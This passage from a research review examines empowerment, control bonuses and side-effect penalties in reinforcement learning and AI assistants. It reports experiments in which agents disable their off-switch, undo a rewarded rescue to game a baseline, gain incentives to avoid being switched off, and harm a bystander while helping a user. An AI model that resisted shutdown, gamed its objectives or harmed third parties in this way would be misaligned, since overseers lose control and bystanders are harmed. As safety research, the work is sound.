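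Unlike empowerment, this objective depends on what the agent actually does. Suppose an agent knows that the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives none, and the buttons have visibly different effects. If it always presses the left button, its action is already certain, so seeing the result adds no information and the agent gets no control bonus. With both weights at 1 and natural logarithms, the best policy is to press the left button 73% of the time, which reduces the average reward from 1 to 0.73.

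Leibfried et al. also propose a second version, in which the agent first learns how empowering each state is and then receives that value as a bonus for being in the state. If the two buttons lead to equally empowering states, the agent now presses the left one every time.

Both versions add up control one step at a time, so they can miss control that takes several actions. In an example adapted from Belikov, a light comes on only if an agent's last two button presses were different. If the agent can't see or remember its first press, and makes both at random, neither press alone carries any information about the light, although the two together determine it. Leibfried and his co-authors avoid this problem by assuming that the agent sees the full state, which would include the first press, but a robot with limited sensors might not see all of it.

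### What did the robots learn?

Leibfried and colleagues first checked their method on a 16-by-16 grid with a reward of 2 at the goal. With all the weight on control, states in the open part of the grid had the highest values, and corners and dead ends had low values. As they moved the weight to reward, the high values shifted towards the goal. In a second grid, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the goal had a low value when all the weight was on control.

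They then trained simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on tasks that included balancing pendulums and making a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid move. They set $\alpha$ to 10 and $\beta$ to 0.1, and ran each experiment with ten random seeds. Both versions improved early learning on the pendulum tasks. The first also helped the ant early on, while the second helped the humanoid and a one-legged hopper.

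The final results were less impressive. The first version beat two older algorithms, DDPG and PPO, on every task except the hopper, but didn't consistently beat soft actor-critic. Adding the second version's bonus to soft actor-critic didn't always help either. Leibfried et al. explain that the best-rewarded states may have low empowerment, in which case the two terms favor different states. They suggest changing the weights on the two terms during training.

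### Help with finding the reward

A designer may want a control term only temporarily, to help the agent explore and find the reward. The term might also break ties between equally good plans, or be a lasting part of what the agent should value. The same formula can express all three uses, but they need different weights and different tests.

Exploration is difficult when rewards are sparse. If an agent gets no reward until it has found a key, opened a door and reached a goal, it cannot learn from most of its early attempts which actions were useful. A control bonus gives it feedback before it reaches the goal.

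In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), Massari, Biehl and colleagues tested such a bonus in three small grid worlds. They trained one network to predict the next observation from the current one, and another to predict it from the current observation and the agent's action. The bonus was the difference between their errors, which should be large when the action affects the next observation. For comparison, a "curious" agent received a bonus for observations unlike those it had seen before. The table shows the average number of time steps before each agent solved the task, over ten runs. A run that never succeeded counted as 10 million steps.

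| World | No bonus | Curiosity | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms with closed doors | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| A key and a locked door | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| A corridor with a key and two doors | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

The empowerment bonus made a large difference in the first world and no statistically significant difference in the second. In the third, the agent with the bonus beat the agent without it, with a p-value of 0.041. But the researchers used one-sided tests and chose the direction after looking at the learning curves. A two-sided test would give 0.082, above their threshold of 0.05, so only the first world provides good evidence that the bonus speeds up learning.

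*Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, by Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi, reports more consistent results. Their robot has to move a can to a waste bin. It can push the can directly or use a picker, which holds on to the can and is able to swing it round in a single step. Fetching the picker first is fastest, but the robot can't know this until it has learned to use the picker.

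Rasheed and colleagues introduce object empowerment, for which the agent observes only the position of one object, here the can. The can then has an average of 1.4 bits of possible movement with the picker and 0.6 without it. In another room, where the robot starts with its tool in hand, the average is 0.52 bits for the picker and 0.28 for a broom, which only pushes. Adding a small multiple of this measure to the reward made learning faster in every case:

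| Task | Attempts needed without a bonus | Attempts needed with a bonus | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the picker and use it | 37,438 | 28,841 | 23% |
| Use the picker | 15,555 | 11,672 | 25% |
| Use the broom | 52,872 | 37,658 | 29% |

For the first task, Rasheed and colleagues also tried a bonus based on the whole state, including the positions of the robot and the tool. It reduced the number of attempts to 31,003, a smaller gain than from counting only the can's positions. Counting only those positions assumes that the can matters, so part of the advantage may come from knowledge of the task. They accept that a tool with high object empowerment may be useless for a task that needs the object in a position where the tool can't put it.

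The size of the bonus also matters. In the positions the researchers mapped, the picker's object empowerment was at most 4.3 bits. They multiplied it by 0.07, so the bonus was at most 0.30 per step. Each step before the can reached the bin carried a penalty of 1, so the robot could not gain reward overall by playing with the can instead of finishing.

With a larger bonus or no cost for delay, it might do just that. Belikov argues that an agent rewarded for empowerment can get stuck flipping a switch with many settings. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes a case where empowerment is 1 bit while a display is active and zero when it is off. A bonus would keep rewarding the agent for leaving the display on, even after the agent had learned everything about it. Belikov suggests giving agents limited energy, so that they have to leave the switch to recharge, but has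 not yet tested this.

### Does control still help once the agent knows the reward?

A state's value already includes the usefulness of control for earning reward. In the first example, state B leads to 16 states, but its value is only 0.4. If this is its optimal value, even the best plan from B earns just 0.4, and the bonus counts control twice. For an agent that already earns the most reward possible, adding a control term can't raise the expected reward and may lower it.

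*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may bias a trained policy away from the best one, and describes a weight on the bonus that shrinks over time. In the 2025 pre-training work mentioned above, an agent instead learns to maximise empowerment before it receives the reward for its actual task.

A newer experiment gives more support for keeping the bonus. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates empowerment from recorded behaviour and adds it as a bonus while an agent learns tasks such as moving a cube or getting through a maze. On five datasets, the agent learned faster and performed better than with the same learning method without the bonus. This is good evidence that control helps an agent learn, but an agent can perform better during training just because it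 found the reward sooner. To test whether the bonus is still useful once agents have found the reward, researchers could remove it from half of the trained agents, train all of them further and compare the results. Neither Leibfried et al., Massari et al. nor Rasheed et al. did this, so their results show faster learning but don't establish a lasting benefit.

A tie-breaker can be useful even when the agent knows the reward perfectly. From cell 2, the robot can take a shortest route to the charger through cell 3 or cell 6. Both are middle cells with the same ordinary empowerment. But from cell 3 it can continue through cell 4 or cell 7 without delay, while from cell 6 it has to go through cell 7. Cell 3 therefore has 1 bit of goal-directed empowerment under the strictest standard, and cell 6 has none. Choosing cell 3 makes the route no longer and helps if something blocks cell 7.

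Using control only to break ties between plans is closest to the original advice to keep one's options open when everything else is equal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani observed similar behaviour in their world with two goals, where the agent stayed on a path towards both for as long as it could. However, exact ties are rare when an agent has to estimate values. A designer could treat plans as tied if their values differ by less than, for example, 0.01, but then the agent may give up almost 0.01 of reward for a tiny gain in control.

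A lasting control term makes sense if the reward function leaves something out, for example because the agent will receive other tasks later. If the designer has some idea of what those tasks will be, averaging over possible rewards uses that knowledge, while an empowerment bonus ignores it. Someone might also value control for its own sake and accept a loss of reward to keep it.

Even then, a bonus with a small weight can have a large effect if the agent receives it at every step. The voucher for eight meals provides 3.17 bits for as long as the agent keeps it. Suppose that eating a meal gives a reward of 1 and ends the bonus, and that the discount factor is 0.99. Delaying the meal by one step reduces its value by 0.01, so a bonus of just over 0.003 per bit is enough to make the agent keep the voucher forever. If the agent received the bonus only once, it would have to be more than 0.3 per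 bit to outweigh the meal.

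## Do penalties on lost states and on lost value behave differently?

A designer can penalize an agent for the possibilities it takes away instead of rewarding it for the control it keeps. Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room as fast as possible, and a vase stands in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot has no reason to avoid breaking the vase. Researchers call this kind of damage a side effect. No designer can list everything a robot should leave alone, so around 2018 researchers began to look for a general penalty. One proposal penalizes lost states and another penalizes changes in value. The two designs are otherwise the same, so they are easy to compare.

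Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out the shared design. At each step, the agent receives

$$R(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}).$$

$R$ is the task reward, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the agent's action leads to. The baseline $s'_{t+1}$ is a state to compare it with, such as the one that would have resulted from doing nothing. The function $d$ measures the difference between the two, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. With a suitable $\beta$, the robot goes round the vase to avoid the penalty but still breaks eggs when somebody asks for an omelette.

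### One push of a box

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and her co-authors propose, is the average loss of access to states:

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(V_x(s')-V_x(s),\,0\big).$$

$V_x(s)$ measures how easily the agent can reach state $x$ from state $s$. It equals $\gamma^N$ if the quickest route takes $N$ steps, and 0 if there is no route. $\mathcal S$ is the set of all states.

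Attainable utility preservation (AUP) comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. It replaces the states with a set $\mathcal R$ of auxiliary reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the task:

$$d_{AU}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal R}\big|V_r(s')-V_r(s)\big|.$$

$V_r(s)$ is the attainable utility, the most value that the agent could obtain from $s$ if $r$ were its reward. Gains count as well as losses. (The original version also divides by the total attainable utility after doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.)

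Suppose a box stands in the middle of a short passage. A robot can push it to the left and back again, or push it into a corner, where it stays for good. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore the robot's own position and set $\gamma$ to 1, so that only the possible places for the box matter. If the robot does nothing, the box can still end up in any of the three places. After a push into the corner, it has lost two of them, so

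$$d_{RR}=\tfrac13(1+1+0)=0.67.$$

For AUP, we need some auxiliary rewards. Here are two that a random number generator might produce, with the value of a state taken to be the reward for the best place where the box can end up:

| | Left | Middle | Corner | Best after doing nothing | Best after the push | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Second reward | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

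The AUP penalty is the average change, 0.25. If each step reduces the robot's total reward by 1, pushing the box into the corner saves two steps, and the penalty is applied once, then the robot keeps the box out of the corner when $\beta$ is above 3 under relative reachability or above 8 under AUP.

With a different set of auxiliary rewards, the two penalties are equal. Suppose each place has its own reward function, which gives 1 if the box is there and 0 otherwise. The changes are then 1, 1 and 0, and the AUP penalty is also 0.67. Relative reachability is therefore close to a special case of AUP in which every state is an equally weighted goal and only losses count.

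Both penalties differ from a penalty on lost empowerment. Suppose a box will roll into the left of two rooms unless the robot pushes it into the right one. Once in a room, the box can never leave, and each room has four places for it. The robot can choose among four places in either case, so its empowerment over the box is 2 bits and a penalty on lost empowerment would be zero. If the robot pushes the box into the right room, relative reachability counts the four places in the left room as lost, because it compares states one by one instead of comparing totals.

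### Compared with what?

Krakovna and her co-authors built small grid worlds to show how a penalty can go wrong. In one, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent receives a penalty once the customer has eaten the sushi, since nobody can bring it back. The agent therefore takes the plate off the belt.

One remedy is to compare each state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the agent is no longer penalized for it. But in another environment, the belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent gets a reward for lifting it off. The agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

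The *stepwise* baseline, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced, compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that step only. The penalty for moving the vase applies once, when the agent earns the reward, and the agent has no reason to put the vase back. To catch delayed damage, such as a vase that will fall off the belt three steps later, the agent also has to simulate doing nothing from then on.

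Turner and colleagues compared versions of the penalty in five grid worlds. The agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet moving towards someone. For AUP, they used 30 auxiliary rewards with random values for every state.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
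| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, baseline of never acting | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

AUP passes five tests and relative reachability passes three, but the lower rows show why. The version of relative reachability tested used a baseline of never acting and counted only losses. AUP fails the vase test with the same baseline, and fails the off-switch test if it counts only losses. An agent that does nothing in the off-switch world is soon shut down and can then achieve nothing. Disabling the switch increases what it can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone does not apply.

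Turner and his co-authors drew the same conclusion, and expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also counted gains. A revised version of the 2018 paper supports most of this prediction. Both measures passed the sushi and vase tests with the stepwise baseline, as well as a test with a box that the agent could push into a corner. Both failed the sushi test when the baseline was the starting state. In the off-switch world, with a baseline of never acting, both measures failed when they counted only losses and passed when they also counted gains. The researchers had no results there for relative reachability with the stepwise baseline.

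The choice of measure did matter in one comparison. An older penalty depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. In the box world, the agent can't restore the starting position after pushing the box, because it ends up on the other side of it. It therefore receives the maximum penalty whether it pushes the box to a recoverable place or into the corner, so it takes the shorter route through the corner. Relative reachability and AUP both avoided this problem.

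These results show what the penalties can do when their weight, $\beta$, is well chosen. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of $\beta$ in each world and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. A designer can't choose $\beta$ this way for a robot that faces an unknown side effect.

### A door left open

Later work found a fault in the stepwise baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, doing nothing would also leave the vase broken, so walking away adds no further penalty.

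Krakovna and colleagues therefore returned to the baseline of never acting. To stop the agent from putting rescued vases back on the belt, they suggested rewarding every state in which the task remains complete. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) objected that a continuing reward gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off, and that some tasks have no final state to reward. They considered the problem unsolved, because a good baseline would have to let the agent close the door but not undo its task.

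Doing nothing may also be dangerous. If an agent driving a car on a motorway does nothing, the car will crash, so almost anything else the agent does will look harmless against that baseline.

Changing $d$ from lost states to lost value solves none of these problems. Counting gains as well as losses also has a drawback, because it penalizes the agent for improvements that nobody asked for but everyone would welcome.

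### A reward learned from random movement

The two measures differ more in what the agent must calculate. Exact relative reachability requires the distance between every pair of states, which means a trillion pairs in a world with a million states. AUP requires the attainable value for each auxiliary reward, of which there may be only a few.

Krakovna et al. (2020) used a neural network to approximate a closely related measure, which rewards the agent for staying able to reach possible future goals that would also have been reachable if it had done nothing. In deterministic worlds, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. In a puzzle with three boxes, where the exact method ran out of memory, the approximation reduced side effects from 3 to 1.04 per attempt. In the simpler box world, where the exact method avoided side effects completely, the approximation reduced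 them from 1 to 0.22.

SafeLife, a set of video-game levels with billions of possible states, was a harder test for AUP. The levels use the rules of the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the levels, considered neither relative reachability nor AUP ready for large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tried AUP on SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020).

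The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the researchers collected images of its surroundings. A neural network learned to compress each image into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The researchers didn't choose this reward for any connection with what people want. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of the reward it could obtain from different situations. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, it learned the actual task and was penalized for changes in that amount.

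The tasks were to build grey patterns or remove red cells, and the reward ignored green cells. The researchers measured side effects by how far the final arrangement of green cells differed from what would have developed without the agent. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
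|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A simple penalty for any cell that differed from its initial state prevented more side effects than AUP in the second and fourth tasks, but it reduced the reward. In the third task, where cells change by themselves, the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward.

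The size of AUP's benefit is uncertain. The researchers adjusted its settings on the first task, where it did best, and tested the agents on their training levels. In a further set of runs on that task, the standard settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. In those runs, AUP still caused fewer side effects than the unpenalised agent when every attempt used a new level. But using four or eight auxiliary rewards made the results worse, which surprised the researchers because extra rewards had helped in the small grid worlds. With a high enough penalty, the agent stopped moving.

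The experiment is good evidence that an arbitrary reward can reduce side effects in a large world, but it didn't include relative reachability, so it isn't good evidence that protecting value works better than protecting states.

### Why can an arbitrary reward help?

Breaking a machine makes many goals harder to achieve, even goals that have little in common. Turner and colleagues suspect that one randomly chosen auxiliary reward was enough because an action that destroys value under most reward functions will probably destroy it under that one too.

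This can fail in the box example. If the second reward in the table were the only auxiliary reward, the robot could push the box into the corner without penalty, even if its owner needed the box on the left. A single random reward ranks the corner highest one time in three, and the chance that five independent rewards all do is only about 0.4%. But this assumes that every place is equally likely to be the best. In SafeLife, the auxiliary reward depends on one number that summarises an image, and a small object that matters a lot to somebody might hardly affect that number.

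Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli prove a limit on how much attainable value can change when the agent can undo its action. Suppose it can always get from its present state to the baseline, and back, within five steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.97, the attainable value of the two states differs by at most 4.7, out of a possible 33.3. This holds for every reward function, including the one people care about. But a small change under the auxiliary rewards doesn't prove that the agent could undo its action or that the true loss is small.

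A later paper explains when an average over rewards is the right thing to protect. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022), an assistant begins with a probability distribution over what its designer might want. At each step there is a probability $p$ that the designer reveals the true reward function. Until then, the assistant does best by maximising, with an adjusted discount factor,

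$$(1-p)\,\mathbb E[R(s)]+p\,\mathbb E[V^*_R(s)].$$

The first term is the average reward now. The second, which is closely related to POWER, is the average value the assistant could obtain once it knows the true reward. Both averages use the designer's actual uncertainty. If random rewards poorly describe what the designer might want, the theorem gives no reason to protect the agent's ability to pursue them.

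Relative reachability has the same weakness because it weights every state equally. Krakovna and her co-authors acknowledged in 2018 that people value access to some states much more than others, and suggested learning the weights from human feedback. Lindner and his co-authors argue more generally that a penalty needs some notion of value to distinguish harmful changes from harmless or welcome ones.

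*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline and several value functions but penalises only losses, the choice that led agents in the 2019 tests to disable the off-switch. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) note that AUP requires an optimal value function for each auxiliary reward, gives no principled way to set the penalty's weight, and offers no guarantee about how often harm will occur.

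Both measures also protect the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about AUP and the future-goals method. Suppose a strong robot leaves a crate against someone's bedroom door, and the person inside can't get out. The robot can move the crate at any time, so it has lost almost nothing and receives almost no penalty.

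## What do experiments show about empowerment and getting what one wants?

If the robot protected the options of the person in the bedroom instead of its own, it would move the crate away from her door without having to know why she wanted to get out. Since 2020, several teams have built assistants on this idea and tested whether the people they help, most of them simulated, get better results. The assistants rarely maximise empowerment itself, because channel capacity is hard to calculate in all but tiny worlds. Each team uses a substitute, and the choice of substitute explains some of the results.

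### Spread and choice

Yuqing Du and colleagues ran an early experiment in *Assistance via Empowerment* (2020). In their grid world, a simulated person has to reach a goal while avoiding two blocks. The assistant can move the blocks one cell at a time but doesn't know the goal. It simulates many random walks by the person and uses the variance of her final positions as a score. If blocks fence her in, the walks all end close together, so moving a block out of her way raises the score.

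Variance is easy to calculate, but it can be high even when empowerment is zero. Suppose someone stands on a row of cells numbered 1 to 9. If she can choose among cells 4, 5 and 6, she has 1.58 bits of empowerment, and choosing at random gives her final position a variance of 0.67. If a gust of wind throws her to cell 1 or cell 9 with equal probability whatever she does, she has no empowerment, but the variance is 16. An assistant that maximised variance would therefore choose the second case over the first.

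Du and her co-authors also reported that their method helped real people steer a simulated spacecraft while sharing the controls with an assistant.

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques (2022) had an assistant maximise the choices of another simulated agent. They measured choice in different ways, including the number of states the other agent could reach and the entropy of those states. In three environments, the assistants did about as well as assistants trained directly to cooperate, and sometimes better. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) point out that the method assumes an agent's future depends only on its own actions, an assumption that fails when several people share a space.

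### Influence in a kitchen

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use the person's actual behaviour instead of random movement. Their assistant maximises

$$\mathcal E=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(A_t;\,S^+\mid s_t)\Big].$$

$A_t$ is the person's action at step $t$, and $S^+$ is the state a random number of steps later, about ten on average if $\gamma$ is 0.9. This measure resembles the customer's realised influence at the drinks machine, so an option the person never uses adds nothing to it.

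The assistant estimates the information by learning to predict later states both with and without knowing the person's latest action. If she puts an onion in a pot, and knowing this quadruples the predicted probability of a later state with finished soup, the action counts as 2 bits of influence over that state.

Myers and colleagues first made Du's grid world harder. With two blocks, their new method and the assistant that maximised variance ended up about equally good, although the new method learned more slowly. With more blocks, the new method did much better, while the assistant that maximised variance did worse than one that acted at random.

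They then turned to Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program that imitated recorded players took the part of the human. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Influence | Inferred reward | Variance | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
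| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Maximising influence gave the best result in every kitchen. The assistant that tried to infer the human's reward function was hardly better than the random one in the first kitchen and much worse in the last. This supports the argument that a wrong guess about what someone wants can be worse than no guess, although the researchers tested only one method of inference. The poor results for variance are weak evidence about empowerment, because a random walk rarely leads to a cooked dish.

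In the ring-shaped kitchen, one pot was nearly full, but the human had begun to fill another. The influence-maximising assistant waited for the human to add an onion to the second pot, then added one itself. It followed the human's lead because this gave the human's actions more effect, even though finishing the fuller pot might have produced soup sooner.

### What does the link to reward assume?

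Myers and colleagues also prove that influence can guarantee a minimum reward. Let $\mathcal J$ be the person's average reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\beta$ measure how consistently she picks better actions over worse ones. If $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, then

$$\mathcal J\;\ge\;\frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal E}.$$

Because of the square root, doubling her influence raises the guaranteed reward by only about 41%. Her actual reward may already exceed the new guaranteed level, in which case it need not rise.

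The proof relies on how much information her actions carry about her reward function, a quantity close to goal revelation. It assumes that she can eventually reach every state and that all ways of spreading reward over the states are equally likely. The second assumption makes her as likely to care about a pattern of switches as about getting into a room, and counting states weights them equally in the same way. Myers et al. note that other reward distributions would need a correction in favour of the states that people are more likely to want. That correction would be a preference component.

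The theorem also assumes that she knows how good each action is, given what the assistant will do. It therefore doesn't apply to the customer who is unaware that somebody has swapped the buttons on the drinks machine.

Myers and his co-authors give an example of their own in which influence and wants conflict. A family with a new child has fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children.

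### Scrambled controls

Simulated people usually know how their controls work, so experiments on people who don't know need real participants. In *First Contact* (2022), Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan studied such people using interfaces that turn signals like key presses, eye movements or hand gestures into computer commands. They scored an interface by the mutual information between a person's signals and the changes that immediately followed, on the theory that people's signals are less noisy when an interface is intuitive.

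Like goal revelation for the drinks machine, this score stays the same when somebody swaps the controls. If a person uses four arrow keys equally often and each key always works, all 24 ways of assigning the four directions to the keys score 2 bits, including those where the "up" key moves the cursor left.

Reddy and his co-authors have the interface change to raise the score while the person keeps attempting her own tasks, so she can get used to the assignment that emerges. This worked in a small study in which 12 people moved a cursor with a perturbed mouse. Across 540,000 recorded examples, the score had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with success at the task, so more information tended to go with more success, with many exceptions.

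### An assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often suggest a long block of code and guess wrong about one part of it, so the programmer has to find and fix the mistake. Ellis and colleagues want the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

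The assistant learns from finished programs. Starting from a random point in a program, a language model estimates how likely each next piece of text was. The assistant learns to suggest the text up to the point where the combined probability falls below a limit. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the combined probability is 0.85 after three words and 0.42 after four. With a limit of 0.8, the assistant learns to suggest the first three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

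The training doesn't measure what the programmer can bring about. It is linked to empowerment because a word's influence on the rest of the program can't exceed the uncertainty about that word, so a programmer gives up little influence by leaving predictable words to the assistant. But an unpredictable word needn't be important. Whether she calls a variable "total" or "result" may be hard to predict, and the choice gives her influence over the later text because the name reappears throughout the program, but it doesn't change what the program does.

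In the first test, another language model played the programmer. It worked on 554 competition problems, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and then adding a few words of its own. Ellis and colleagues compared their method with training on suggestions of a fixed length, 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and with an untrained assistant. The table gives the share of problems solved:

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Stops at decisions | Fixed length | Untrained |
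|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% |

The abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over fixed-length training, but the average across the six pairings is 107%, and only one pairing comes close to 192%. In four of the six, fixed-length training made the assistant worse than no training, so the untrained assistant is a fairer comparison. The average improvement over the untrained assistant is 84%, which is still large.

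Some features of the test favour a cautious assistant. The simulated programmer couldn't change earlier code, so it could never repair a bad suggestion it had accepted. The results also don't include a programmer working alone. Some of the gain may therefore come from the assistant getting in the way less, which is useful but different from helping someone do more than she could by herself.

In a second test, eighteen real people each spent 25 minutes on a programming problem alone, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One assistant was trained to stop at decisions, though with a much looser limit on the combined probability, about 0.06 instead of 0.8. The other was untrained and made suggestions of up to 20 tokens.

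Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would rather use the first assistant. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.031. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance. The first assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant. People accepted 8.1% of the first assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the other's. They also deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion with the first assistant.

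Ellis and colleagues don't report whether people solved the problem more often or more quickly. Comparing this would have been difficult anyway, because everyone had already practised on the same problem. The study is fairly good evidence that people prefer an assistant that interrupts them less, but it doesn't show that they got more done with one.

What people like may also be a poor guide to how much control they have. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, warns that systems trained for short-term satisfaction may learn behaviour that undermines people's empowerment in the long term. It found that severe cases were a small share of conversations, but AI assistants have so many users that thousands of potentially disempowering interactions still happen every day. The study uses "empowerment" to mean something like people's clarity, confidence and capacity to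 act on their values, and no one has measured that in bits.

### Do successful AI agents have more influence?

The correlation between influence and success may be stronger for AI agents pursuing tasks of their own. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents EELMA, a program that estimates how much language-model agents affect what they later observe. EELMA converts an agent's actions and the text the agent reads into lists of numbers, then trains a network to match each action with the state that followed.

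If the network can always pick the right state out of 64 candidates, the estimate is $\log_2 64$, or 6 bits. With 64 candidates, the estimate can't go higher than this, however much influence the agent has. Like Myers and his co-authors, Song and his co-authors measure the information under the agent's actual behaviour, not the maximum over everything it could do.

Researchers tested agents in text-based games and in realistic tasks involving websites and software tools. According to their paper's abstract, empowerment "strongly correlates with average task performance", and an online summary gives correlations of 0.83 to 0.94.

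A high correlation between influence and success could be due entirely to differences in skill, so it doesn't show that more influence would make an agent more successful. An agent that can't log in to a website keeps getting the same error message, so its actions have little effect and it fails at its task. A more skilful agent gets past the login page, which raises both scores. An agent trained to increase its influence might instead learn to switch a page between ten languages, which would add as much as 3.3 bits without completing anything.

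The measure may still be useful for monitoring. If nobody has defined success in an environment, an operator could use a sudden rise in an agent's influence to decide where to look.

### Helping one person at another's expense

All these experiments concern the influence of one person or agent. One shortcoming Heitzig and Potham list for empowerment based on channel capacity is that it has no way to combine several people's power, and Yang and colleagues tested what this can lead to.

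In one set of grid-world experiments, an assistant helps a simulated user in the presence of a simulated bystander. Each person gets a reward for reaching a goal, and one person's success doesn't reduce the other's reward. In one example, the user starts in a corner, trapped by a box. The assistant pushes the box into a narrow hallway, where it blocks the bystander. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by moving out of the way. In another example, the assistant can freeze the bystander for four steps. It gradually learns to do this more often, although its only objective is to increase the user's empowerment.

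The bystander lost empowerment and reward in all four hand-built examples, whether the assistant maximised an estimate of empowerment, the variance of final states, the number of reachable states or their entropy. The researchers also tried 110 arrangements of the goals and keys in one example, and the bystander lost empowerment in 106. All 110 used the same walls, so they are closer to one example with many goals than to 110 independent tests.

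A revised version of the paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, uses randomly generated layouts on five-by-five grids. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 56% of these layouts, depending on the version of the environment.

To estimate someone's empowerment, the researchers try each of her possible first actions many times. Everybody then moves at random for two more steps, and the estimate is the mutual information between her first action and her final position. This estimate is much lower than her three-step empowerment because the two random steps hide much of the effect of her first action. On an open floor with five actions, for example, she can reach 25 cells in three steps, which gives 4.64 bits, but the estimate is only 0.71 bits.

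A layout counts towards the 27% to 56% if the bystander's estimated empowerment is even slightly lower than with an assistant that acts at random. The percentage therefore shows how often she lost empowerment, not how much. Because even a tiny loss counts, chance differences between runs could produce losses in up to half of the layouts even if the assistant had no systematic effect on her. The hand-built examples are better evidence because their losses were statistically significant and we can see what caused them.

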